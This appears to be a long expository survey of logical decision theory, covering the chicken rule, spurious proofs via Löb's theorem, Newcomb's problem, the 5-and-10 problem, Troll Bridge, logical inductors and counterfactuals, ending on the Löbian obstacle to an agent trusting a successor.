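□⊥ is false exactly when S is consistent. □□⊥ is false when S does not prove its own inconsistency, which means that S + Con(S) is consistent. Call that system S+1, let S+2 be S+1 together with Con(S+1), and so on, as with PA+1 and PA+2. In general, □ⁿ⊥ is false exactly when S+(n−1) is consistent, where S+0 is S. An agent with n actions therefore needs S+(n−1) to be consistent.

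Σ₁-soundness is enough for any number of actions. If S is Σ₁-sound, it is consistent, so □⊥ is false. Because □⊥ is a false Σ₁ sentence, S does not prove it, so □□⊥ is false too. The same reasoning shows that □□□⊥ is false, and so on for each further □. Lemma 2 assumes full soundness, which is more than the rule requires.

One comment on Slepnev's post derives the result for action 1 and claims that later actions work the same way. Another commenter tried action 2 and could prove only that S + Con(S) is inconsistent. The same consistency assumption appears when the agent is a formula of arithmetic instead of a program with an oracle. The diagonal lemma supplies a formula that refers to its own provable behaviour, and the usual proof that this formula chooses well between two actions assumes that PA+1 is consistent.

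A comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives a matching count for the much wider class of agents whose choices depend only on facts about provability. The commenter thinks one can prove by induction that if PA+m is inconsistent, such an agent has at most m+1 possible actions. The chicken rule reaches this limit. If S+m is the first inconsistent system in the sequence and the agent has more than m actions, it takes action m+1.

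### The agent that always takes action 2

Let S be T, the unsound theory PA + ¬Con(PA), and continue to assume that PA is consistent. Then T is also consistent, so □⊥ is false, but T proves that T is inconsistent, so □□⊥ is true.

T proves that T proves every sentence, including ¬A₁. From this and the agent's code, T proves that the first check succeeds and the agent returns 1. So T proves A₁, and therefore ¬A₂. Because T is consistent and proves A₁, it does not prove ¬A₁. The oracle therefore answers no for action 1 and yes for action 2, so the agent takes action 2.

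The payoffs don't affect this. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes both boxes and receives a thousand dollars. In the 5-and-10 problem, it takes whichever bill its designer listed second. The finite-search agent described earlier takes the 10 dollars even when it uses T, so in this problem the oracle makes an agent more vulnerable to an unsound system.

If S is inconsistent, the oracle answers yes to the first question and the agent always takes action 1. With the actions in Newcomb's problem numbered as above, that earns a million dollars. An agent with an inconsistent system thus does better than an agent with T, but only because of the numbering.

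An unsound system can satisfy the requirement for two actions and fail it for three. PA + ¬Con(PA+1) is an example, if PA is sound. The rule never makes the agent act when there are two actions, but when there are three, the agent always takes the third. Even with two actions, the agent can make the mistake described earlier and buy a worthless ticket, this time one that pays if a search through the proofs of PA+1 finds a contradiction. The rule stops S from proving things about the agent's choice, but S can still prove false statements about the rest of the world.

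A commenter on Slepnev's post says that the order of the checks doesn't matter, because the rule makes the agent act only if S is unsound. That is right for a single agent facing Newcomb's problem, but the order can matter between two agents, even with a sound S.

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma and differ only in that the first checks "defect" first and the second checks "cooperate" first. S proves that if S is inconsistent, the first agent defects and the second cooperates, for payoffs of 3 and 0. If S proved any other payoff for the first agent's defection, it would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. So 3 is the only payoff the first agent could find for defecting, and similarly, 0 is the only payoff the second could find for cooperating. Since defecting always gives a payoff of at least 1, the second agent never cooperates. If the first agent found a payoff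 of 3 for defecting, it would defect and, because S is sound, receive 3. But that would require the second agent to cooperate, which it never does. So the first agent finds no payoff for defecting and gives up.

### Proving the guarantee outside S

S cannot prove Lemma 2, which implies Con(S). A sound S also cannot prove that the agent takes only the closed box. If it did, it would prove A()≠2, and the rule would make the agent take both boxes.

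One reader of Slepnev's post took this as a refutation. Any system that contains arithmetic and proves A()=1 also proves A()≠2, so the reader concluded that the system used to analyse the agent must be unsound. The reply was that this system is not S, and the agent acts only against proofs in S. A commenter suggested that if S is PA, the argument is probably valid in something like ZFC, the standard system of set theory.

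The derivation of □ⁿ⊥ shows that far less than soundness is enough. PA proves every step of the derivation for S = PA, so PA+2, which has Con(PA+1) as an axiom, proves that the agent takes only the closed box. PA+1 does not prove this, because PA proves that the agent takes both boxes if PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. To rule out that case, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

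### A version without an oracle

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) compares the chicken rule to the standard proof that no program can decide which programs halt. That proof builds a program that runs the supposed decider on itself and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts. Under the chicken rule, the agent likewise acts against any proof its own proof system finds about its action.

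Nesov also shows how to apply the rule with a finite search. Let L be the length of the longer of the two proofs in Lemma 1. The agent examines proofs in order of length, so it has a payoff for each action by the time it has covered length L. A spurious payoff therefore matters only if its proof is no longer than L. Combining that proof with the correct one for the same action gives a proof, at most a little over 2L long, that the agent does not take the action. The agent therefore first searches all proofs up to that length for one of A()≠a, for any action a, and takes a if it finds one.

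Nesov assumes that S is sound, but consistency is enough here for any number of actions, because the run is finite and S can reproduce both the failed and the successful checks.

The agent's designer must know L in advance. A commenter pointed out that lengthening the first search changes the agent's code, which might lengthen the proofs about payoffs and so increase L. Nesov agreed that this could happen. It doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because the proofs in Lemma 1 never use the definition of A(). In other worlds, the designer would need a bound on L that stays valid after the search is lengthened.

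### Other search orders

An agent might avoid spurious proofs without an explicit rule if it looked for payoffs in the right order. Benson-Tilsen works out exactly when this succeeds, in a model where PA proves the true payoff of every action. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs, asks an oracle about each in turn, and records the first one that PA proves. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, choosing the later action in a tie.

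Only the first payoff on each list affects the choice. If the agent records a wrong payoff for an action, PA proves both that payoff and the true one, so it also proves that the agent does not take the action. PA then proves every payoff for that action, so the oracle would have said yes to the first one on the list. The agent therefore records either the first payoff on the list or the true one.

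Say that action A overrides action B if A's true payoff and the first payoff on A's list are both higher than the first payoff on B's list. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take B. The agent then records the first listed payoff for B and a higher payoff for A, so it does not take B. PA can verify this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent does not take B.

In the 5-and-10 problem, if the lists begin with 5 for the 5-dollar bill and 0 for the 10-dollar bill, taking the 5 dollars overrides taking the 10. Assuming that PA is sound, Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent takes the unique action that overrides every better action and is not overridden by any worse one.

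A designer who doesn't know the true payoffs must therefore prevent any worse action from overriding a better one. Benson-Tilsen concludes that the only way to guarantee the best action is to start every list with ∞ or with the highest possible payoff. This is another form of the chicken rule. PA proves that an action pays ∞ only if it proves that the agent does not take that action. If it did, the agent would record ∞ for that action and then take an action recorded at ∞, which would contradict the soundness of PA.

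The proof of this conclusion assumes that the overridden action's payoff can be arbitrarily high. As a small exception, some other orders also work if payoffs have a maximum. Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, the list for action 1 starts with 10, and the list for action 2 starts with 5. Because PA is sound, the agent's record for the action it takes is true. To take action 1 when action 2 is better, the agent would have to record 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, but then action 1's payoff really would be 10, and no action could be better. To take action 2 when action 1 is better, it would have to record 10 for both, but then action 2's payoff really would be 10. So this order always leads to the best payoff, although the second list does not start with the maximum.

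Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that plays chicken without a separate rule for doing so. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the actions in a fixed order. It returns the first action that PA proves leads to that outcome. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, PA also proves that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent then returns either that action or another that PA proves leads to the best outcome.

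Their explanation of why this agent works relies on the consistency of PA, and has the same gap as the first version of Slepnev's lemma. Suppose that the agent uses T, that the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and that the agent considers them in the order Med, Low, High. The agent first asks whether T proves that Med yields 3. T proves that T is inconsistent, so T proves that the answer is yes and that the agent returns Med. T therefore proves that the agent does not return Low, and hence that Low yields 3. But T does not prove that Med yields 3, so the agent goes on to ask the same question about Low and returns Low, the worst action. The gap hardly matters for PA, since few people who accept that PA is consistent doubt that PA+1 is.

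A later design, escalating modal UDT, switches to a stronger proof system after each failed search, from PA to PA+1 and so on, so the later systems can prove that the earlier searches failed. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes a world in which one action yields 5 and the other yields 10 or 0, depending on what PA+100 proves about the agent. If the agent makes fewer than 100 searches, none of its systems can prove PA+100 consistent, so it never proves that the other action yields 10. It takes the first action and gets 5, while an agent that always takes the other action gets 10.

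### The cost in self-knowledge

Benson-Tilsen objects that an agent following the chicken rule seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. Still, Benson-Tilsen takes the theorem about search orders as some evidence that agents cannot avoid this problem if they know all the logical consequences of their beliefs.

The rule is less restrictive than it may seem, because it stops S from proving what the agent will do but does not stop it from proving conditionals about the agent's action. As Nesov points out, the Prisoner's Dilemma requires only such conditionals. The agent needs a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent cooperates, and this does not require a proof that the agent will cooperate.

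A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested a less drastic rule that would let the agent keep its self-knowledge. The agent would ignore any action that S proves it does not take, and choose the best of the others. A reply objected that if S proved that the agent takes some action, the agent would take it because of the proof, without comparing it with any alternative. It would be predicting its action from the laws of nature instead of working out what it should do.

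The rule is harder to apply to an agent that uses probabilities. Such an agent evaluates an action by calculating the expected payoff on the assumption that it takes the action. If it is certain that it won't, it has to condition on something with probability 0. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is for the agent to immediately take any action to which it assigns probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this rule may only make the action's probability infinitesimal.

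*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls the rule a "hack" and argues that it misses some spurious proofs. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it. We might use a brain scan to prove that the agent will picture 5, without first proving that it will choose 5. If it chose 10, it would have pictured 10, so assuming it chooses 10 leads to a contradiction, from which we can prove any payoff for choosing 10. The essay describes a similar case with a perfect predictor.

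This objection doesn't work against the oracle agent. S proves that the agent pictures 5 and that choosing 10 would mean picturing 10 instead, so it also proves that the agent does not choose 10. The oracle reports that this proof exists even if nobody has written it down, so the rule applies. An agent with a finite search could miss the proof if its first search were too short, so Nesov makes that search longer than the search for payoffs. The essay also objects more generally that the rule removes one contradiction without explaining what "if the agent had chosen 10" means.

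### What the agent learns about the actions it does not take

S proves a sentence exactly when the sentence holds in every structure that satisfies the axioms of S. So if S proves A()=2 → U()=1,000, then U()=1,000 holds in every such structure where the agent takes both boxes. The ordinary natural numbers are not one of these structures, since the agent in fact takes only the closed box. In the structures where the agent takes both boxes, an extra "infinite" element counts as a proof that it does not, and this triggers the chicken rule, which makes it take both. By the derivation above, □□⊥ holds in all these structures, so in them S + Con(S) appears to be inconsistent.

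In Newcomb's problem this does no harm, because taking both boxes pays the same whatever the agent's reason. In the following world, the reason matters:

```
U():
    if A() = 2: return 5
    if A() = 1:
        if S proves "A()≠1": return 0
        return 10
```

If S is sound, it never proves A()≠1 about an agent that returns 1, so action 1 yields 10. But the oracle agent takes action 2. To see this, let φ be the sentence A₁ → □¬A₁, "if the agent takes action 1, then S proves that it does not".

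Suppose that S proves φ. Then S proves that action 1 has payoff 0 and action 2 has payoff 5. If the agent still takes action 1, it cannot have chosen it by comparing these payoffs. It would need a proof of a different payoff for one of the actions, but S would then prove that the agent does not take that action, and the chicken rule would have applied before any comparison. So the agent took action 1 because of the chicken rule, which means that S proves ¬A₁. This establishes φ. S can carry out this whole argument, so it proves □φ → φ and, by Löb's theorem, φ.

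S therefore proves that action 1 yields 0. If S is sound, the chicken rule never makes the agent act, so the agent compares 0 with 5 and takes the 5. An agent that always takes action 1 receives 10. This happens even though every theorem involved is true and the chicken rule works as intended.

This world is arguably unfair, because the payoff depends on what S proves about the agent and not only on what the agent does. A stronger proof system also solves this example. If the world checks for proofs in PA and the agent uses PA+1, the agent takes action 1 and receives 10. However, that agent would fail in a world that checks for proofs in PA+1.

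The example is troubling because the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. The agent gives up when S proves no payoff for an action, but here S proves exactly one payoff for each action, so by its own standard the agent has all the information it needs. The Troll Bridge problem, in which a troll destroys a bridge if the agent crosses it and the agent's proof system is inconsistent, supports the same objection to the rule.

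### Reasoning about a substituted agent

Some readers of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested, as readers of the 2010 post had, that the agent replace the calls to A() in U() with each possible action and compare the payoffs. Such an agent needs no chicken rule, even though it can prove what it will do, because a proof about what A() returns doesn't affect the replacement.

But it defects against a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it does not replace the copy. One commenter therefore revised the proposal so that the agent would first look for programs in U() that it can prove equivalent to itself, then replace all of them together. Another commenter agreed that this would work if every step were valid, but doubted the instruction to go through every program in U().

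Another proposal gives every agent a small probability of being replaced by one that acts at random. Every action then has a positive probability, so the agent never has to assume something impossible. But if the replacements are independent, the agent no longer treats its copies' actions as linked to its own. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent normally takes both boxes. When a random replacement takes only the closed box, the predictor has most likely run the normal agent and left that box empty, so taking only the closed box seems to pay almost nothing. If the agent normally takes only the closed box, the same reasoning makes taking both seem to pay an extra thousand. The agent prefers both boxes in either case.

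If the random replacements always affect the agent and the predictor's copy together, the agent gets the right answer, but someone has to specify which programs count as copies. Another commenter considered replacing A() with an equivalent program that is opaque to S, which would give S a consistent account of each action without the chicken rule. The commenter concluded that this was less interesting than it had seemed, because anyone able to find every instance of A() in the world has already solved the problem the proofs were meant to solve.

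## When the payoff depends on the agent's own consistency

An agent needs a trustworthy proof system to choose well in Newcomb's problem and the 5-and-10 problem. In Troll Bridge, unlike in those problems, the payoffs also depend on that system. The agent, whose proof system is PA, can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The payoff is 10 for crossing safely, −10 for an explosion, and 0 for staying.

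```
U():
    if A() = stay: return 0
    if PA proves a contradiction: return −10
    return 10

A():
    for u = 10, 0, −10:
        for a = cross, stay:
            if PA proves "A()=a → U()=u": return a
```

Both programs consult an oracle about what PA proves. A() always returns an action, because PA proves A()=stay → U()=0. A() follows the chicken rule for crossing without needing a separate instruction to do so, like the agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe.

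We still assume that PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe and any program that crosses receives 10. But this agent stays, and PA proves that if it crosses, it receives −10.

Abram Demski's essay *Troll Bridge* (2019) made the problem widely known. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat and thinks, but isn't sure, that the troll story came from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

### The proof that crossing pays −10

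Let C be the sentence "A()=cross", and let B be the sentence C → U()=−10. Each line below is a theorem of PA.

1. C → (□(C → U()=10) or □(C → U()=0)). From the code of A(). The search never gets as far as −10, because the check for staying at 0 succeeds.
2. (□B and C) → □¬C. From line 1 by D1 and D2, because U() cannot return two different numbers.
3. □¬C → C. From the code of A(), because a proof of ¬C gives a proof of C → U()=10, and the first check then succeeds.
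4. □¬C → □⊥. From line 3, as for the first action under the chicken rule.
5. (□B and C) → U()=−10. From lines 2 and 4 and the code of U().
6. □B → B. From line 5.
7. B. From line 6 by Löb's theorem.

Only line 7 uses Löb's theorem. As with the spurious proofs, the implication needed to apply it follows from the two programs, without assuming that PA is sound or consistent.

The agent stays as long as PA is consistent. PA proves B, so if it also proved a payoff of 10 or 0 for crossing, it would prove ¬C. By the reasoning in lines 3 and 4, PA would then be inconsistent.

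Demski's informal version of the proof supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that supposition. Stuart Armstrong objected that this step is invalid in general. We cannot infer χ → φ from χ → (□φ → φ). For example, if φ is ⊥ and χ is □⊥ → ⊥, the premise is trivial, but the conclusion is equivalent to □⊥, the claim that PA is inconsistent. The derivation above avoids this problem by making crossing the first half of B, so that no supposition remains at line 6.

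### Eisenstat's earlier example

Eisenstat published a simpler example, before anyone told the story of the troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured, roughly, that if a false sentence φ had been true, ψ would have been true as well whenever PA proves φ → ψ and has no comparably short proof of φ → ¬ψ. In Eisenstat's example, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 yields 5.

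```
U():
    if A() = 2: return 5
    if PA proves a contradiction: return 0
    return 10

A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10": return 1
    return 2
```

Eisenstat uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to show that PA proves A()=1 → U()=0. We reason in the theory V, which is PA plus the axiom "A()=1 and U()≠0".

- Action 1 would pay 0 if PA were inconsistent. Since the payoff is not 0, PA is consistent.
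- The agent takes action 1, so its search succeeded, and PA proves A()=1 → U()=10.
- PA can verify that the search succeeded, so PA also proves A()=1, and therefore U()=10.
- PA thus proves the extra axiom of V. Adding to a consistent theory something it already proves cannot produce a contradiction, so V is consistent.

V therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem V is inconsistent. This means PA refutes V's extra axiom, which is the same as proving A()=1 → U()=0. The agent takes action 2 and receives 5, although a program that just returned 1 would receive 10.

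PA does not prove the opposite conditional, A()=1 → U()≠0, because some models of PA also satisfy the sentence that PA is inconsistent, and in these the agent takes action 1 and receives 0. Garrabrant's conjecture therefore implies that the agent would have received 0 if it had taken action 1. Eisenstat finds this answer wrong. We would expect 10, and even someone unsure of that would hardly be certain of 0.

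Limiting the length of the search does not help. If A() examines only proofs of at most n symbols, PA can prove A()=1 → U()=10 after all, because a record of the agent's run shows that it returns 2. But any such proof is longer than n symbols, because otherwise the agent would have found it and returned 1. The proof that action 1 yields 0 is much shorter, since its length grows only in proportion to log n. The conjecture therefore gives the same wrong answer for this agent.

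### Staying, and being certain of an explosion

The agent in Troll Bridge has a good reason not to cross. It acts only on proofs, and the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. Demski accepts this but objects to the agent's reasoning. The agent ought to be uncertain about what would happen on the bridge, but PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent also reasons as if it could control whether PA is consistent by choosing whether to cross, although PA's consistency is a fact of arithmetic that doesn't depend on that choice.

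The agent can cross if it uses a stronger proof system than the one the troll checks. Suppose that A() uses PA+1 and the troll still checks PA. Con(PA) is an axiom of PA+1, so PA+1 proves in a few lines that crossing yields 10, and the agent crosses and receives 10. But if the troll checks PA+1 instead, the derivation above works with PA+1 in place of PA, and the agent stays. An agent using PA+2 would then cross, but not if the troll checked PA+2. The agent selling tickets on the consistency of PA had the same difficulty, since no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

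An agent that assumed its own consistency would do worse than one that stayed off the bridge. If the agent and the troll both used R, the inconsistent system formed by adding Con(R) to PA, the agent would find a proof that crossing is safe. It would then cross, and the troll would blow up the bridge.

Armstrong also objected that the argument depends too much on the agent's code. An agent that crosses by default when it finds no useful proof could cross without having proved anything about the bridge, so its crossing would not be a sign that PA is inconsistent. Demski replied that designers would then need a way to choose the right default in advance, which he thinks impossible. He also suggested changing the troll so that it blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses by default. He expected the proof to work for this version but had not checked it in detail.

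### An agent that should be able to take risks

An agent that uses probabilities has less excuse for staying, because it doesn't need a proof that the bridge is safe. With payoffs of 10 and −10, it should cross whenever it thinks the probability of an explosion is below 1/2.

*Troll Bridge* describes such an agent. It assigns probability 0 to every sentence that PA refutes, and therefore probability 1 to every sentence that PA proves. It chooses as follows:

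- If it gives crossing probability 0, it crosses.
- If it gives staying probability 0, it stays.
- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if there is a tie.

The first two instructions are a form of the chicken rule. The troll now blows up the bridge if the first instruction causes the agent to cross.

Let B again be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". Suppose that PA proves B and that the agent crosses. If the agent gave crossing a positive probability, its expected payoff for crossing would be −10, because it is certain of B. Staying has an expected payoff of 0, so the agent would have stayed. It must therefore have crossed because it gave crossing probability 0, in which case the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. So if PA proves B, then B is true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves B. The agent is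 then certain of B and stays.

The size of the loss makes no difference. The proof uses only the fact that an explosion is worse than staying, so the agent would refuse to cross even if the loss were only 0.000001. An agent weighing that loss against a gain of 10 should cross unless it puts the probability of an explosion above about 99.99999%, but this agent doesn't weigh them because it is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion.

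Changing how the agent breaks ties doesn't help either. If it crosses when there is a tie, we can have the troll blow up the bridge in that case too, and the same proof works.

A more promising objection is that no real agent is certain of everything PA proves. One commenter pointed out that if □B means "PA proves B", an agent with limited time may not have found the proof and may still expect crossing to pay. If □B means "the agent's own search finds a proof of B", the agent responds to the proof, but the ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't apply to a limited search. Demski answered that the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. He granted that a limited agent might not find it, and cited Critch's version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. That theorem makes the claim plausible for an agent with a long enough search, but the result still has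 to be worked out for particular agents.

### Learning from experience

One possible fix is to have the agent explore, as many learning programs do, by occasionally choosing an action at random to find out what it does. The agent would then sometimes cross the bridge and could learn from the result.

Demski argues that exploration is related to the chicken rule. A looser form of the rule makes an agent take any action whose probability falls below some small threshold. Random exploration also makes the agent occasionally take actions it would otherwise avoid, but the randomness comes from outside the agent's beliefs. He therefore considers a troll that blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent.

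The agent now faces the bridge repeatedly. Suppose it can prove that crossing pays −10 in a particular round, but it crosses anyway. It did not cross for the expected payoff, because it also proves that staying pays 0. Either it was exploring, or it gave crossing probability 0, which would mean that PA is inconsistent. The bridge explodes in both cases. Löb's theorem again gives a proof that crossing pays −10, and the agent stops crossing except when it explores. Experience cannot correct the belief, because the bridge explodes every time the agent explores by crossing.

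A program that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning can also fail to cross. If it first expects the bridge to be dangerous, it crosses only when exploring, and the explosions confirm its expectation. But if it first expects the bridge to be safe, it crosses on purpose, receives 10 and keeps crossing. Demski doesn't count this as a real case of Troll Bridge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he proposes that a real case must pass two tests. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its initial beliefs, and we must still have the sense that it could just cross and be fine. A troll that also punished crossings by any agent without a record of earlier successes would defeat all these learning programs, but it would fail the second test because no program could ever build that record.

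*Troll Bridge* also covers logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and revise them as they compute. The probabilities are prices in a market where simple programs, called traders, bet on sentences. Traders that bet well gain wealth and so have more influence on the prices. According to Demski, an agent that uses a logical inductor and explores might cross the bridge for a long time, receive 10 each time and apparently learn that the bridge is safe. Eventually the inductor would find the Löbian proof, and the agent would stop crossing. Demski omits the proof of this result because it is more complicated than the others, so this claim has less support than the results for the agents above.

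### Bad estimates that nothing refutes

Logical inductors can also keep bad estimates for reasons that don't involve Löb's theorem. Garrabrant shows this for the 5-and-10 problem in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). The agent repeatedly chooses between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill. Each time, it uses the inductor to estimate the expected payoff of taking each bill, then takes the one with the higher estimate.

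Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the 5-dollar bill will pay 5 if the agent takes it, and that the 10-dollar bill will pay, say, 0 if the agent takes that instead. The market cancels each bet if the agent does not take the corresponding bill. The trader is rich enough to set both estimates, so the agent takes the 5 dollars. The first bet was accurate and the market cancels the second, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The other traders never have enough money to change the estimates by much.

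As with spurious proofs, the agent avoids the 10 dollars because of an estimate it could refute only by taking them. A commenter suggested draining the rich trader's wealth by adding traders that bet on every action being possible. The reply was that this would not work, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10 dollars. The reply also treated the rich trader as a worst case. The behaviour of these markets is hard to analyse precisely, and the reply left open how far such cases correspond to real problems.

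With random exploration, the agent sometimes takes the 10 dollars, and it eventually takes them in almost every round in which it does not explore. Garrabrant sees two problems with this. An agent that makes many decisions will eventually explore a disastrous action. An action may also have different results when the agent takes it at random than when it does so on purpose. In his example, taking the 10 dollars earns a small reward, and a much larger one depends on how strongly a predictor expects the agent to take the 5. The predictor shares the agent's beliefs and can't tell when it will explore, so in any given round taking the 10 dollars looks better, whatever the predictor expects. The agent settles on the 10 dollars, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent misses the larger reward.

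Another commenter pointed out that proofs can solve the simple 5-and-10 case. If the inductor gives probability 1 to whatever has been proved and follows the basic rules of logic, the short proof that the 10-dollar bill pays 10 overrides the rich trader. In Troll Bridge, the same rule makes the agent certain that the bridge will explode. A designer therefore cannot fix both problems just by making the agent's probabilities follow PA more closely.

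### In defence of the agent

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent reasons sensibly. One restated the agent's argument this way: If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea. Then I have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent, and the bridge blows up.

This is a good defence of the agent that acts only on proofs. Like Eisenstat's argument, the restated one uses Gödel's theorem and never supposes that the agent has a proof that crossing is bad. It also reaches a true conclusion about the program, which crosses only if PA is inconsistent. Anyone who knew the code and saw the agent step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion. Another commenter accepted this but thought such a prediction suits an observer and not the agent, which is still deciding and should consider only the effects of its action.

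Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. A commenter replied that this reasoning can be sensible, because a player whose skill varies from day to day should treat a foolish-looking move as evidence of a bad day and be careful with plans that need skill later. Demski conceded the point, but maintained that the reasoning is crazy if the move looks foolish only because the player expects to follow it with foolish moves.

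He remained unsure whether the proof-based agent makes this mistake. He thought its inability to prove the bridge safe could be an independent reason not to cross. The agent with probabilities has no such reason, because it is allowed to take a risk. It expects an explosion only because of a proof that supposes it already expects one. The probabilistic version is therefore much stronger evidence of a mistake.

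Defenders of proof-based agents have also argued that it is perfectly reasonable for the agent to treat the consistency of PA as under its control. Demski thinks the case against these agents depends almost entirely on whether this is unreasonable. One commenter imagined the agent arguing that PA would be inconsistent if a ball both stopped and kept rolling, or if an agent did something its source code implies it will not do. An agent that uses PA cannot rule out either, the commenter argued, because it cannot rule out that PA is inconsistent.

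Demski replied that this confuses a contradiction in the world with a proof of a contradiction in PA. PA proves that the ball does not both stop and keep rolling, since it refutes every contradiction, but it does not prove Con(PA). An agent that uses PA can therefore be certain that the world contains no contradictions and still be unsure whether PA proves one.

### Reasoning backwards from the action

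Eisenstat thinks the problem is that the argument runs from effect to cause. The agent's proof search causes its action, but the argument goes from the assumed action to the search's success, and from that success to conclusions about PA. Each inference is logically valid, but this is not how we normally work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

A standard method for causal diagrams avoids such inferences. To find the effects of changing something, we cut the arrows that lead into it and keep those that lead out. If we force a barometer to read "storm", we do not conclude that a storm is coming, because we have cut the link from the weather to the reading. Eisenstat's example shows that we need a similar method for logical facts, and he did not think one existed.

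Demski draws a parallel with the smoking lesion, a problem in decision theory. A lesion makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. Evidential decision theory treats an action as evidence about its outcome. Smoking is evidence of cancer, so under the theory, people should not smoke, even though quitting would not remove the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, since it would make both the agent cross and the troll blow up the bridge. A proof-based agent also treats its action as evidence, because it adds "I cross" to what it knows and works out what follows.

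Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he is dissatisfied with the usual setup of the original problem. He has defended evidential decision theory against many such criticisms, including the one about the chess player, but says those defences do not work against Troll Bridge.

### Crossing in spite of a proof

An agent might try to avoid the bad proof by not looking for it. One commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggested that the agent could stop thinking about the bridge when further thought seemed dangerous, or return to its earlier beliefs after finding the proof. Demski objected that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other estimates had become reliable. An agent that wrongly judged a line of thought harmful would also have no way to correct itself. An agent that returned to its earlier beliefs would need a reason not to repeat the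 same reasoning, and could work out from that reason what it was supposed to have forgotten.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski looks for an agent that accepts every proof it finds and still crosses. He distinguishes conditional from counterfactual expectations. A conditional expectation is what the agent predicts after adding "I cross" to its beliefs, and it must respect any proof about crossing. A counterfactual expectation is the estimate the agent uses to choose. Demski suggests treating it as subjective, as many people treat probabilities, and looking for the few rules it must obey. One rule is that if the agent takes an action, the result it expected from that action must follow. This lets the agent test its expectations by acting on them.

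This blocks the Löbian argument at the step from "the agent proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent does not cross". Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If it had a proof that crossing yields −10, its conditional expectation for crossing would fall, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. It would then still cross, and could do so without giving crossing probability 0 or relying on an inconsistency, so the troll would not act. This argument therefore cannot show in PA that a proof of B would make B true, and Löb's theorem does not apply. In practice the agent never finds such a proof, and both of its expectations for crossing can be 10.

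Demski also argues that the two expectations need to agree in practice, because if they differ, someone can offer the agent a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Eisenstat had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for letting them differ freely. Demski reports that Eisenstat later accepted the Dutch book argument and came to favour counterfactuals closer to conditional expectations.

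A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactual expectation departs from what it has proved. Demski answers that this troll would punish everyone who decides differently from evidential decision theory. Since evidential agents do not cross either, nobody should cross, and the bridge is no longer a test that a better agent could pass. A commenter on the original essay had raised a related worry, that an agent willing to act against a proof might also do so when the proof is right. Demski accepts this risk as necessary for crossing. He thinks experience should shape an agent's counterfactual expectations, so an agent that had crossed many such bridges safely could reasonably expect to cross the next one safely.

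Demski had not constructed a theory with the properties he wanted, so it is hard to judge whether this would work. The rules would have to make the two expectations converge as the agent learns, but let them differ when the agent considers a proof it has not found. His example shows that the two requirements are compatible for one agent at one bridge, but he chose that agent's expectations by hand.

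In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent would want to change its own way of deciding, and set some of these problems aside by assuming that the world is "fair". Informally, they consider it unfair to punish an agent for the details of how it thinks. This assumption seems to rule out the trolls that respond to exploration or to an agent's probability for crossing. It is less clear that it rules out the original troll, which checks only whether the agent crosses and whether PA is consistent, and would give 10 to any program that crossed.

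## Trusting a successor that uses the same proof system

None of the agents so far needed the reflection schema, but an agent needs something like it when it must approve another agent whose proofs nobody has found yet.

Suppose agent X is deciding whether to hand its work to a successor, Y. Both follow the rule of taking an action only after finding a proof in S that the action is safe. (If Y finds no such proof, it shuts down, which we assume is safe.) X can therefore hand over only if S proves that doing so is safe. X can't check Y's proofs in advance, because Y will face situations that X has not seen and may be able to search through far more proofs, so X has to argue from Y's rule.

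### The Löbian obstacle

For each action b, let safe(b) be the sentence "action b causes no disaster". X would like to prove the following:

1. If Y takes b, then □safe(b). From Y's code.
2. □safe(b) → safe(b).
3. If Y takes b, then safe(b). From lines 1 and 2.

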